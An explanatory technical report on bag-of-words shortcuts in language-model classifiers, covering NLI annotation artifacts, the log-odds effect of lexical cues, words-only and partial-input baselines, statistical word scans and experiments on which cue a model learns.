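# Bag-of-Words Shortcuts in Language-Model Classification

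## What a bag-of-words shortcut is

A text classifier sorts texts into classes, such as spam and ordinary mail, or harmless and dangerous requests. Many classifiers now use language models, which can in principle take the whole meaning of a text into account. A bag-of-words shortcut is a rule by which such a classifier reacts to particular words without doing the reasoning the task requires. The rule works only when those words go with the same labels as they did in the training data.

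The best-known case comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or leaves open another (the hypothesis). In one premise, a man on a water board holds a line, and a boat seems to be towing him. The hypothesis is "A man is not sitting still on the water." A man under tow is moving, so the correct label is entailment. But the hypothesis contains "not", and in the usual NLI training data, negation words are far more common in contradictions. A classifier that has learned this pattern leans towards "contradiction".

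The pair comes from *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021). Two of the researchers took ordinary hypotheses, here "A man is moving on the water", and reworded them to include a negation without changing the meaning. Across 180 such rewrites, the added negation on average shifted a trained NLI model's predictions towards contradiction and away from entailment. Similar pairs also occur unintentionally. In one printed in *Mind the GAP* (2024), the premise gives the total cost of the postal service in 1988 as about $36, which entails the hypothesis that it cost citizens "almost nothing".

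Negation goes with contradiction because of how people wrote the data. For SNLI and its successor MultiNLI, two large NLI datasets, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues observed in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) that negating something is a quick way to write the false sentence. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, a worker wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". The contradiction label is correct here, but the data as a whole has too many contradictions of this sort and too few entailments like the one about the water board.

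### Tokens, counts and scores

A bag of words describes a text by the words it contains and how often each occurs, ignoring their order. "The actor paid the doctor" and "The doctor paid the actor" have the same bag of words, but if only the actor paid anyone, the second sentence is false. TF-IDF reweights the counts so that words found in most texts count for less. In its basic form, it multiplies a word's count by log(N/n), where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every text therefore gets a weight of zero.

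A words-only baseline is a simple classifier, usually logistic regression on TF-IDF counts, that shows how well texts can be classified by their vocabulary alone. Logistic regression learns one weight per word, multiplies each weight by the word's count, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. The sum is in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of a label's probability to that of its alternative. With natural logarithms, which this report uses throughout, a probability of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, 0.8 to log 4, or 1.39, and 0.2 to −1.39. Log-odds are convenient because independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale.

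AUROC, a common measure of a classifier's quality, is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scores have an AUROC of about 0.5. Below 0.5, the classifier tends to score negative examples above positive ones. A classifier that has learned nothing rarely gets far below 0.5 on a large test set, so one that does is probably using a signal that is correlated with the wrong label.

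Engineers turn a language model into a classifier in three main ways. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on labelled examples of the task, which changes the model's weights. Often a new final layer converts the model's representation of the text into one probability per label. Prompting gives the model instructions, with or without examples, and leaves its weights unchanged. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, for example, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) tell a model to answer A if a biography describes an attorney and B if it describes a paralegal, then compare the probabilities the model gives the two letters. A probe is a small classifier, often another logistic regression, whose input is the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. Training on the labelled examples changes only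 the probe.

Fine-tuned models and probes can learn any regularities in a labelled dataset. A prompted model may never have seen labelled data for the task, but its pretraining text and any examples in its prompt have their own regularities.

### When a cue becomes a shortcut

A cue is a surface property of a text, such as a word, that correlates with the label. The intended feature is the property the label should record, which in NLI is whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. A cue leads to a shortcut when it predicts the label in the training data, the model relies on it, and the correlation may not hold in the texts the model later classifies.

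These conditions call for different kinds of evidence. Counting words in the training set is enough to show that a cue predicts the label, but not that the model relies on it, since the model may have learned something better. To test reliance, one can change the cue in the input and compare the effect on the output with that of a matched control, an edit of the same size and kind that leaves the suspected cue unchanged. Whether the link between the cue and the label can break depends on who will write the later texts and for what purpose.

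The definition follows *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which sorts decision rules by the data they work on. An overfitted rule works on the training examples and little else. A shortcut also works on in-distribution test data, meaning new examples from the same source as the training data, but fails on out-of-distribution data, which comes from a different source. The intended solution works on all three.

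Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules separate the classes: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller. The network learned to use position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when position no longer indicated the class. A person would sort by shape, but as they point out, the network cannot infer that preference from the training pictures.

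### Words that properly carry the answer

A classifier can rely on single words and still do what its makers want. If the task is to sort news by topic, a report full of "goalkeeper", "penalty" and "offside" is almost certainly about football, and those words are a large part of what makes the label correct. A sports reporter's name in the byline may predict the topic just as well in the training data, but that link ends when the reporter moves to the politics desk.

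*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) makes the same distinction using the sentence "the pizza was amazing". Suppose that the reviewers in some dataset like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" are correlated with positive reviews. The correlation with "pizza" depends on who wrote the reviews, since other reviewers might dislike pizza. The correlation with "amazing" depends on the word's meaning, so it would probably hold for any group of reviewers. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" also leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

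Gardner and colleagues argued in 2021 that in language understanding every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, because context can always change what the word contributes. Eisenstein replied with a toy grammar that generates short reviews. In this grammar, no single part of the sentence carries information about the sentiment only if reviewers like every dish equally and exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones use a negated phrase. Real text will almost never meet these conditions, so a definition that treats every correlation as a shortcut would count nearly every word as one. A word can also affect the label without being correlated with it. When the grammar is balanced, a negation on its own carries no information about the sentiment, yet adding one to a review still reverses it. Eisenstein concludes that identifying the correlations that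 pose a real threat requires knowledge of the task.

Negation is hard to classify as a shortcut because it is both a cue and part of the meaning. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) handles it with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the word with another that fits the context changes the correct label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with a different label gives that text the original label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, and a model should ignore it. The word "not" in NLI scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. For example, "The differential will not grow" contradicts a premise that says the differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, but nobody can tell what the label should be if "not" is blanked out.

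A good NLI model has to respond to "not". The shortcut is to predict contradiction whenever the word appears, regardless of the words around it. Someone testing a classifier therefore can't treat every change of answer after a one-word edit as a defect. A sentiment model has a defect if its answer changes when one director's name is swapped for another, but an NLI model that changes its answer when "not" is deleted may be working correctly.

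### How far a cue moves the prediction

Matton and colleagues give a formula for the size of a cue's effect. It divides a text into the content that bears on the label and the cue, whose value s might be "present" or "absent". Suppose that within each class the cue is independent of the content: among positive reviews, for example, those that mention pizza are otherwise no warmer or cooler than those that do not. Bayes' rule then splits the odds into two factors:

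P(label 1 | content, s) / P(label 0 | content, s) = [P(label 1 | content) / P(label 0 | content)] × [P(s | label 1) / P(s | label 0)]

If the model has learned the probabilities of its training data, taking logarithms gives

model's log-odds = log-odds from content alone + λ(s), where λ(s) = log [P(s | label 1) / P(s | label 0)].

The term λ(s) is the same for every text with the same cue value. It is positive if that value is more common in class 1, negative if it is more common in class 0, and zero if it is equally common in both. If we treat each word in a text as a separate cue and add up the terms, we get naive Bayes, one of the oldest bag-of-words classifiers.

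If "pizza" occurs in 95% of the positive reviews in a training set and 5% of the negative ones, then λ is log(0.95/0.05) = log 19, or 2.94. Consider a review that has a 0.20 probability of being positive based on its content alone, which is odds of 1 to 4. The presence of "pizza" multiplies those odds by 19, giving 19 to 4, or a probability of 0.83. The word's absence has an equally strong opposite effect, so a review with a content-based probability of 0.80 drops to 0.17 if it never mentions pizza. A cue this strong determines the predicted label for every text whose content-based probability lies between 0.05 and 0.95.

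These two reviews also show how a shortcut can reverse a ranking. The second is more favourable in content, but the first scores far higher with the cue added. If later data pair the cue with the opposite label, the model ranks most pairs of a positive and a negative text in the wrong order. When Matton and colleagues reversed a cue of this strength in a task that involved grading mathematics solutions, the AUROC of their fine-tuned models fell as low as 0.062.

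Cues in real datasets are usually weaker, though not negligible. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, marked every MultiNLI hypothesis that contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". In the training counts listed in *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (2023), at least one of these words appears in 11,158 of 68,656 contradictions (16.3%) and 1,521 of 68,897 entailments (2.2%). Without the neutral pairs, λ is about 2.0 in favour of contradiction, enough to raise a content-based probability of contradiction from 0.20 to 0.65. When all four words are absent, λ is only −0.16. The cue therefore changes the probability substantially for the few hypotheses that contain one of these words and only slightly for the rest, which is one reason an average score can hide it.

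The MultiNLI figure also shows a limit of the formula. Negation is part of a hypothesis's content, so cue and content are not independent within a class, and the 2.0 reflects both legitimate evidence about the label and the habits of crowd workers. Joshi and colleagues likewise note that in NLI data generally, a negation word affects the label, and workers' inclination to negate adds a further correlation. The opening example avoids this problem by rewording the sentence, since "moving" and "not sitting still" differ in the cue but hardly at all in content.

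The derivation also assumes that there are two labels and that the cue's possible values are known. Each value has to occur in both classes, because otherwise λ is infinite. Matton and colleagues also assume that the label comes first and shapes the text. This fits NLI, where workers wrote each hypothesis to fit an assigned label, but it fits less well when annotators label existing texts. In that case, a cue can easily correlate with particular content within a class. For example, the angriest complaints may all concern one product. Finally, the formula assumes that the model's probabilities are exactly right for the training distribution. A model that has only partly learned the cue will shift by less than λ, and an overconfident model may shift by more.

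### Why training leaves the cue in place

A model that meets this last assumption has made no error by the standard of its training. In the training distribution, reviews that mention pizza and whose content alone warrants a 0.20 probability of being positive really are positive 83% of the time. Training usually minimises cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. No predictor has a lower expected cross-entropy than one that outputs the true conditional probabilities, which include the effect of λ. Forcing the model to ignore the cue would therefore raise its loss, both in training and on an in-distribution test set. More data from the same source would only make the estimate of λ more precise.

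The model's predictions become wrong when the proportions change after training. If "pizza" later occurs in 5% of positive reviews and 95% of negative ones, the review in the example has about a 0.01 probability of being positive, but the model still returns 0.83.

This argument does not apply when the content settles the label beyond doubt. The content-based log-odds are then so large that adding 2.94 changes nothing, so an ideal model does not need the cue. A careful reader can settle most NLI pairs from the two sentences. If a model still relies on negation in those pairs, part of the reason must be that it has not extracted all the information in the sentences. A model that uses the content better will rely less on the cue, even with the same training data.

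Even a model that fits its training set perfectly may not have learned to handle the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on MultiNLI and split the results into six groups by label and presence of a negation word. Entailments with a negation word made up 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs, under 1%. The model classified at least 99.9% of the training pairs correctly in every group. On new pairs, its accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% in its worst group. Rare groups can be hard for other reasons, so negation may not explain the whole gap, but the model had fitted the exceptions in its training set without learning a rule that covered new ones.

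### From NLI artifacts to a general account

MacCartney ran a bag-of-words test on early entailment test sets in 2009, before the present terminology was in use. The problem became widely known in 2018, when Gururangan and colleagues, Tsuchiya, and Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, 2018) all trained classifiers on the hypothesis without the premise. These classifiers did far better than chance on some of the standard datasets. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues grouped these findings with failures from other fields as cases of shortcut learning. Their examples included an image classifier that recognised cows by the grass around them and a pneumonia detector that identified the hospital an X-ray came from. The NLI datasets are still in use and still contain these regularities. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized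 Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports 61.6% accuracy on SNLI from the hypothesis alone, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) tries to reduce models' reliance on such regularities through training. Better language models do not eliminate such results, because the regularities are in the datasets.

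## Measuring how much the words alone predict

Because the regularities are in the datasets, anyone who has the labelled texts can measure them before training a language model. They can do this by training classifiers without some of the information the task requires. Logistic regression on word counts has no information about word order. A classifier given only a text's length has no information about its words, and an NLI classifier given only the hypothesis cannot check whether it follows from the premise. If such a classifier beats chance, a language model could reach the same score without using the missing information.

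### Training the baselines

The baselines need the same training and test examples as the language model, and the same metric. If the data contains groups of related texts, such as several hypotheses for one premise or several rewordings of one request, each group should be entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Otherwise a classifier can score well by recognising a group from training. The vocabulary and the TF-IDF weights must also be computed from the training texts alone.

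In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested whether probes for harmful requests detect anything beyond the wording. The main dataset, XSTest, has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe and "How can I kill a person?" is not. Tsatsos merged the prompt types into eight groups, each with safe prompts and their unsafe counterparts, then held out each group in turn for testing and trained on the other seven. Tsatsos used the same splits to evaluate the probes and four text-only inputs.

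| Input | AUROC on XSTest |
|---|---|
| Number of characters | 0.508 |
| Single words | 0.679 |
| Single words and adjacent word pairs | 0.680 |
| Sequences of three to five characters within words | 0.728 |

The probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931. Of the four baselines, character sequences do best, perhaps because they match related forms such as "kill" and "killing", which word counts treat as unrelated. Length predicts almost nothing here, and word pairs add almost nothing to single words. The probes beat the character-sequence baseline by 0.15 to 0.20. Comparing them with single words instead would overstate their margin as 0.20 to 0.25.

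A length baseline can do much better than this. In SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues found that neutral hypotheses tend to be long and entailed ones short. An annotator can quickly write a sentence that must be true by leaving out a detail of the premise, or one that might be true by adding a detail.

Two other reference points are easy to compute: the score from always predicting the most common class, and the score after retraining with shuffled labels. The shuffled score should be close to chance, and if it isn't, something is wrong with the evaluation. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) includes the shuffled control in a ten-way emotion task, where it scores 10.6% against a chance rate of 10%. Logistic regression on TF-IDF reaches 54.6%. A probe on the token embeddings, the vectors a language model assigns to tokens before it takes any context into account, reaches 54.5%, and a probe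 on the model's layer 11 reaches 63.6%. Vocabulary alone is therefore enough to get 83% of the best probe's lead over chance, and the model's processing of context adds about nine points.

A words-only baseline also needs many labels. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, trained one to detect toxic messages, and its AUROC rose from 0.668 with 25 labelled texts to 0.740 with 100, 0.836 with 500 and 0.904 with about 5,000. Word counts don't show that two insults are related, so the classifier has to learn each one from examples, whereas a pretrained model already represents similar words in similar ways. With a few hundred labels, the baseline can badly understate how much the vocabulary predicts.

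### Comparing the scores in distribution

For their main comparison, Lee and Kondor trained the baseline on all the training labels, using up to 10,000 words and word pairs as features. They compared it with a probe on the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model. They also transferred that probe to the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B by aligning the two models' activations, without using labels for the second model.

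| Task | Words-only baseline | Probe on the 7B model | Probe transferred to the 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak detection | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.932 |
| Toxicity | 0.903 | 0.976 | 0.952 |
| Content moderation | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.836 |
| Sentiment | 0.834 | 0.975 | 0.966 |

All figures are AUROC. On detecting jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), the baseline does slightly better than the probe on the larger model. On sentiment, it is 13 points behind the transferred probe. Lee and Kondor attribute this gap to meanings that depend on combinations of words, such as "not bad". That is plausible, but their baseline included word pairs, so it could have learned "not bad" from enough examples. Its sentiment score was also still rising with the number of labels, from 0.710 with 500 to about 0.84 with the full set, so some of the gap may come from words too rare in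 training for the baseline to learn.

A comparison with a prompted model is less even, because the baseline has learned from labels and the prompted model has not. It still shows whether prompting is better than an alternative that takes little compute. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, used 500 examples per dataset, 400 of them for training. On news topics, the words-only baseline had an accuracy of 80.0%, against 89.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 with instructions and no examples. On classifying text into seven emotions, the accuracies were 31.3% and 38.7%. On credit reports rendered as text, the baseline was more accurate, at 62.3% against 50.7%, because the prompted model classified 77% to 85% of applicants as a risk. The baseline's accuracy varied by four to eight points between splits, so only the differences on news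 topics and credit reports are large compared with this variation.

### Comparing them out of distribution

A shortcut and a sound rule both work on in-distribution texts, so scores on those texts cannot distinguish them. The next step is to test all the classifiers, unchanged, on labelled texts from another source. If the language model stays accurate while the baseline gets worse, the model is probably using something better than vocabulary. If both get worse, the model may depend on the same cues as the baseline, or the new texts may be harder.

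In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) report a case in which both a baseline and a language model scored much lower on data from another source. They fine-tuned HerBERT, a Polish language model with 124 million parameters, to flag hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Their baseline was logistic regression on words, word pairs and character sequences. They measured macro F1, which is the average across categories of a score combining precision (the share of flagged texts that were flagged correctly) and recall (the share of texts that should be flagged that were). On in-distribution data, the baseline scored 0.868 and HerBERT 0.911. On Gadzi Język, a set of 520 adversarial prompts from another source, the baseline scored 0.462 and HerBERT 0.496.

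HerBERT thus lost 0.415 and the baseline 0.406. These similar drops suggest that HerBERT learned little beyond the vocabulary, but the second test set is too imbalanced to confirm this. Crime is a correct label for 97% of its prompts, while vulgarity has only four positive examples, so a couple of decisions can move the average by more than the 0.034 gap between the two systems. Micro F1, which pools the decisions from all categories, is no more reliable here, because a rule that labels every prompt only as crime scores 0.910, against 0.778 for HerBERT and 0.642 for the baseline.

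Decision thresholds also affect the comparison. When Górski and colleagues fitted HerBERT's thresholds on part of Gadzi Język, its macro F1 on the rest was 0.699, so much of its fall to 0.496 came from the thresholds rather than from how it ranked the prompts. They did not refit the baseline in the same way. The comparison should either tune both systems' thresholds on the same data or use AUROC, which needs no threshold.

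Tsatsos tested the XSTest classifiers on OR-Bench, a collection of toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The best text-only classifier's AUROC fell from 0.728 on XSTest to 0.640. The four probes, each on a different base model, fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, which is 0.03 to 0.20 above the text-only classifier. On XSTest, every probe had scored at least 0.149 above it. The weakest probe's result resembles one by Wang and colleagues (2026), who found that simple word-count classifiers matched probes at detecting malicious requests and that both failed on new distributions. However, the text-only classifier was trained on only 450 prompts. More labels improved the toxicity baseline, so 0.640 is probably a low estimate of what vocabulary can predict on OR-Bench.

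Lee and Kondor made the test set harder by removing every text that contained any of the baseline's 50 most predictive words. The baseline's AUROC for toxicity fell from 0.904 to 0.751, while the transferred probe's rose from 0.951 to 0.969. The baseline was bound to do worse because its own weights determined which texts were removed. The probe's result is more informative because it shows that the probe can rank toxic messages without those 50 words. Lee and Kondor could not compute a score for jailbreak detection because every jailbreak in the test set contained at least one of the 50 words.

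### Withholding part of the input

For tasks with several inputs, a partial-input baseline is a model trained and tested on only part of the input, which should not be enough to determine the label. The model can be a full neural network, because the missing text is what limits it. The hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues labelled about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI correctly, where always choosing the most common label gives about a third. Poliak and colleagues ran the same test on ten NLI datasets and did better than always choosing the most common label on six, including SNLI, where their model scored 69%.

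Gururangan and colleagues also used the baseline to divide the test set. They called a pair "hard" if the hypothesis-only classifier got it wrong and "easy" if it got it right. The best of the three NLI models they tested scored 86.5% accuracy on the full SNLI test set but 72.7% on the hard pairs, so the overall score had overstated its ability. Some of the hard pairs may also have wrong or debatable labels, which would lower any model's score.

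In multiple-choice tests, the corresponding baseline receives the answer options without the question. The wording of an option can hint at whether it is correct. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, cite earlier work on reading-comprehension tests in which "All above choices are correct" is often the right answer. Models fine-tuned on such tests tend to choose that option even when it is wrong. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four prompted language models only the options from three multiple-choice datasets. In 11 of the 12 model-dataset combinations, the models exceeded the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer position, by up to 33 percentage points.

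Balepur and colleagues found that the models could sometimes infer a suitable question from the options, and that preferences for individual options did not fully explain their high scores without the question. If the options are three rivers and a mountain, a reader can guess what the question was about. Inferring the question takes reasoning, but not the kind the test was meant to measure, so the benchmark score is still too high.

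Another version of the test keeps only words that should be irrelevant. In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie and colleagues (2022) reduced texts to their stop words, such as "the", "of" and "was", and could still predict the class significantly better than chance. Stop words carry little information about a text's subject, but their frequencies vary with its author, source and style. The same method works for any tokens that should be irrelevant, such as punctuation, dates or the fixed phrases of a template.

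### Removing inputs from a finished model

A partial-input baseline trains on the reduced input and measures how well that input can predict the output. Removing part of the input from a trained model instead measures how well that model does without it. The distinction matters in the dispute over Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B that Binz and colleagues fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychological experiments. Its training set, Psych-101, describes more than 10 million choices from 160 experiments in plain text. Each prompt contains the task instructions, what the participant saw, any feedback, and the participant's earlier choices.

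In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) removed the task information but kept the earlier choices. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than cognitive models designed for those experiments. In other tasks, it underperformed when they removed the choice history. They concluded that Centaur may rely on sequential patterns, such as a tendency to repeat the last choice, and make little use of the task information.

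Liu and Ding tested Centaur on the four tasks where it fits human behaviour best. Without the instructions, it beat the cognitive models on all four. It also did so when given a false instruction to always output the letter J. When given only the choices, it beat them on two. In every case it did significantly worse than with the full prompt, so it was using some of the removed information.

Outperforming the cognitive models is a low standard on these tasks. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reprints the cross-entropy of each cognitive model next to that of uniform guessing, with lower values being better. On the gardening task, one of the four, the cognitive model scores 0.91 and uniform guessing scores 0.69. On another, a reinforcement-learning task, the scores are 1.04 and 1.10. A model could therefore lose most of its useful information and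 still outperform the cognitive models.

Oh and Gobet measured the loss directly, using eight smaller models that they had trained on the same data and 27 of the experiments. For a task with k options, uniform guessing has a cross-entropy of log k, and they define the retained information as

R = (log k − cross-entropy with the reduced prompt) / (log k − cross-entropy with the full prompt).

R is 1 if the removal leaves the cross-entropy unchanged and 0 if the model falls to the level of guessing. In a two-choice task, for example, a rise in cross-entropy from 0.44 to 0.48 gives R = (0.693 − 0.48)/(0.693 − 0.44) = 0.84, which is also the average they found after removing the instructions. They then replaced the details of the stimuli and the feedback with placeholders such as "a shape" and "some points", and R fell to −0.12. With only the choices and a minimal list of the options, R was −0.26.

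A negative R means the models did worse than guessing, so on average they depended on what the participants saw and were told. Oh and Gobet also report that Xie and Zhu's result holds on the two sequential tasks it was based on. Both findings can be true because the models seem to use the choice history where it predicts well and the stimuli elsewhere.

However, the negative values do not show that earlier choices are uninformative. A model with no information can score zero by guessing uniformly, so a score below zero means the model made confident predictions from prompts unlike any in its training. To find out what the choices alone can predict, someone would have to train a model only on histories, as Poliak and colleagues did with hypotheses.

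### Scanning for individual words

A baseline gives one score for the whole vocabulary. Gardner and colleagues, in *Competency Problems* (2021), use a simple statistic to find the individual words that correlate with a label. Let n be the number of training examples that contain the word, p the share of those examples that have the label, and p0 the share to expect if the word carried no information. Then

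z = (p − p0) / sqrt(p0(1 − p0)/n).

The denominator is the standard deviation that p would have by chance, so z measures how many standard deviations the observed share lies from the expected one.

Suppose a word occurs in 400 examples of a balanced three-class dataset, and 260 of these belong to one class. Then p is 0.65, p0 is 1/3, and the denominator is sqrt(0.2222/400), or 0.0236. This gives z = 0.3167/0.0236, or about 13.4, which would almost never occur by chance.

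A scan tests thousands of words, so the usual z cut-off of about 2 would flag many by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With 20,000 words, three labels and an overall error rate of 1%, the limit for each test is 1 in 6 million, which corresponds to a z of about 5.1. The z formula is also too lenient for rare words. If 18 of a word's 20 examples fall in one class, z is 5.4, but the exact binomial probability of 18 or more is about 1 in 4.4 million, which is above the corrected limit. An exact test is safer for any word with a few dozen examples or fewer.

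Three details of the counting affect the result:

- Each text should count once, however often it repeats the word.
- If the classes are unequal in size, p0 should be the label's share of the whole training set.
- In a task with two inputs, a word in the premise and the same word in the hypothesis need separate counts.

The test also assumes independent examples. If one annotator wrote 200 of the 400, a single person's habit can produce a large z.

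Because z grows with the square root of n, a weak cue can have a large z if the word is common. A word that occurs in 40,000 examples, 35% of them in one class, has a z of 7.1, but its λ is only 0.07, which hardly changes a prediction. The word in the example has a λ of log(260/70), or about 1.3, in favour of its class over either of the others, if the remaining 140 examples divide evenly. It makes sense to use z to decide which correlations are real, and then to rank those by λ and by the number of texts they affect. The negation cue in MultiNLI has both a high z, about 86 among contradictions and entailments, and a high λ, the 2.0 calculated earlier.

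### Whether every flagged word is a problem

Gardner and colleagues would call every word that passes this test an artifact. Context can always change what a word contributes, so they treat language understanding as a set of competency problems, tasks in which no single word should make one label more probable than another. On this view, correlations between words and labels come from how people select examples. Suppose that positive and negative texts with a certain word are equally common, but annotators then discard a fraction r of the negative ones. The share of positives among the remaining texts with that word becomes 1/(2 − r). Even a mild bias is detectable in a large dataset. If r = 0.2, the share is 0.556, which gives a z of 3.5 when 1,000 texts contain the word and 11.1 when 10,000 do.

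Eisenstein replied that ordinary language does not start from this balance. Suppose a balanced set of reviews has 400 that contain "amazing", and one in ten of those negates the word and nothing else reverses its sentiment. Then 90% of the 400 are positive, and z is 16. This imbalance arises without any annotator discarding examples, because people say that things are amazing more often than they say that they are not.

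The two positions partly concern different purposes. For a test of whether a model understands negation, Gardner's balanced distribution is a sensible ideal, because a model that relies on "amazing" alone should not pass. But a classifier for real reviews loses accuracy if its makers stop it from using the word. Eisenstein's argument applies better to this second case, so a scan can only produce a list of candidates. Someone who knows the task then has to apply to each word the two tests that separated "amazing" from "pizza": a change of authors and a swap of the word.

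The scan also considers one word at a time, so a harmless word can get a high z because it often appears alongside predictive words. For example, a reviewer's name will be associated with negative labels if that reviewer writes "dreadful" in every review. The weights of the words-only baseline are a useful second list, because logistic regression estimates each word's contribution with the others held constant. However, it can still divide the weight arbitrarily among closely correlated words.

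### What a strong or weak baseline leaves open

A strong baseline does not show that the language model relies on the same words, since two classifiers can agree on most in-distribution texts for different reasons. In the content-moderation task, Lee and Kondor's baseline scored slightly higher than the transferred probe on the full test set (0.867 to 0.836). On the texts that contained none of the baseline's 50 most predictive words, it scored lower (0.784 to 0.907). The second comparison uses few texts, and the interval for the probe runs from 0.72 to 1.0, but the toxicity results have the same pattern with a much narrower interval. Liusie and colleagues likewise found that their classifiers did not need stop words to perform well in-distribution, even though stop words alone predicted the class.

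Comparing errors text by text gives a little more information than comparing scores. If the language model fails on the same texts as the bag-of-words baseline and gives the same wrong answers, it is more likely to be relying on individual words. Ambiguous or mislabelled texts can produce the same overlap, so changing the words and observing how the output changes gives stronger evidence.

A baseline's low score does not show that a dataset is free of lexical cues, because the baseline may not have been trained on that kind of data. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports two TF-IDF classifiers, one on words and one on characters, that scored 0.976 to 0.987 AUROC on a broad test set but 0.535 to 0.567 on a set of matched pairs. When the training data included matched pairs, with each pair kept together on one side of the split, the same two methods and a small sentence-embedding model reached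 0.865 to 0.955 across four sets of such pairs. The words did predict the label in these pairs, but in a different way than in the broad dataset.

A baseline will miss other cues however much data it has. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built artificial datasets with trivial patterns that appear only when both parts of the input are present. Suppose, for example, that every premise and every hypothesis contains either "red" or "blue", and that the label is entailment exactly when the two colours match. If all four combinations are equally common, neither colour alone helps predict the label, so premise-only and hypothesis-only classifiers both score 50%, and every single-word z is close to zero. A model that compares the two colour words can still get every answer right.

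Logistic regression on the words of both inputs also fails here, because it adds up a separate contribution from each word and cannot represent a match between the inputs. Lee and Kondor show the same limit in synthetic data where the label depends on whether two binary values are equal. A linear classifier had a balanced accuracy of 50.1%, while a classifier that could multiply features together had 100%. For tasks with two inputs, it is therefore worth adding features that connect them, such as the number of words they share or pairs made of one word from each.

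Feng and colleagues found cues of this kind in SNLI too. Some SNLI pairs counted as hard because a hypothesis-only classifier got them wrong. When the researchers added simple patterns from the premise to a hypothesis-only model, it classified 15% of these pairs correctly.

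## Which cue a model learns when several fit the training data

Baselines and word scans find cues that a model could use, but they don't show which one it will use. The training loss doesn't distinguish the cue from the intended feature either if the two always agree. Suppose a training set for separating code from prose has all its code in Spanish and all its prose in English. Detecting Spanish then fits the training set as well as detecting code, just as shape and position fit equally well in the pictures of stars and moons. Which one the model learns depends on how the pretrained model represents texts and on which solution the optimiser reaches.

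A probe on fixed activations shows how the representation can decide. Suppose that being in Spanish instead of English shifts a text's average activations by a vector u, and being code instead of prose shifts them by v. The two training classes then differ by u + v. If training penalises large weights heavily, the probe's weights point roughly in that direction. Measured from the midpoint between the classes, Spanish prose lies at (u − v)/2, so its score is

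(u + v) · (u − v)/2 = (|u|² − |v|²)/2.

A positive score puts the text in the same class as Spanish code. If the language shift u has length 3 and the code shift v has length 2, Spanish prose scores 2.5 and English code scores −2.5. The probe therefore sorts both by language, although language and code fit the training labels equally well. The calculation assumes that the two shifts add, which is only approximately true of real activations.

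### One strength per feature

A 2026 experiment on the language model Qwen3-1.7B tested which of two features a classifier learns when both fit the training data. It covered 37 features, including language, negation density, formal register, lying, sycophancy and planted strings of random characters. The researcher built a two-by-two grid for each pair of features that could form one (663 of 666), trained classifiers on two opposite cells, such as Spanish code and English prose, and tested them on the other two. Training on each pair with the correlation in both directions gave 1,326 comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, with the same topics in both classes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each passage had the intended features.

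One classifier was a full fine-tune, with a prompt that asked for category X or Y and named neither feature. Another was a probe on activations averaged over the passage. The result of a contest, D, is the classifier's log-odds in favour of feature A's answer over feature B's, averaged over the two held-out cells. The researcher then gave each feature a single strength s, choosing the values by least squares so that

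D(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B).

Each cue can be given a single strength, like a chess rating, and the difference between two cues' strengths predicts which one a model learns. Strengths fitted without a given pair predicted which of the two cues was learned in 92.4% of cases for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes. A bag-of-words predictor was right about 67% of the time, so differences in vocabulary explain only part of the pattern.

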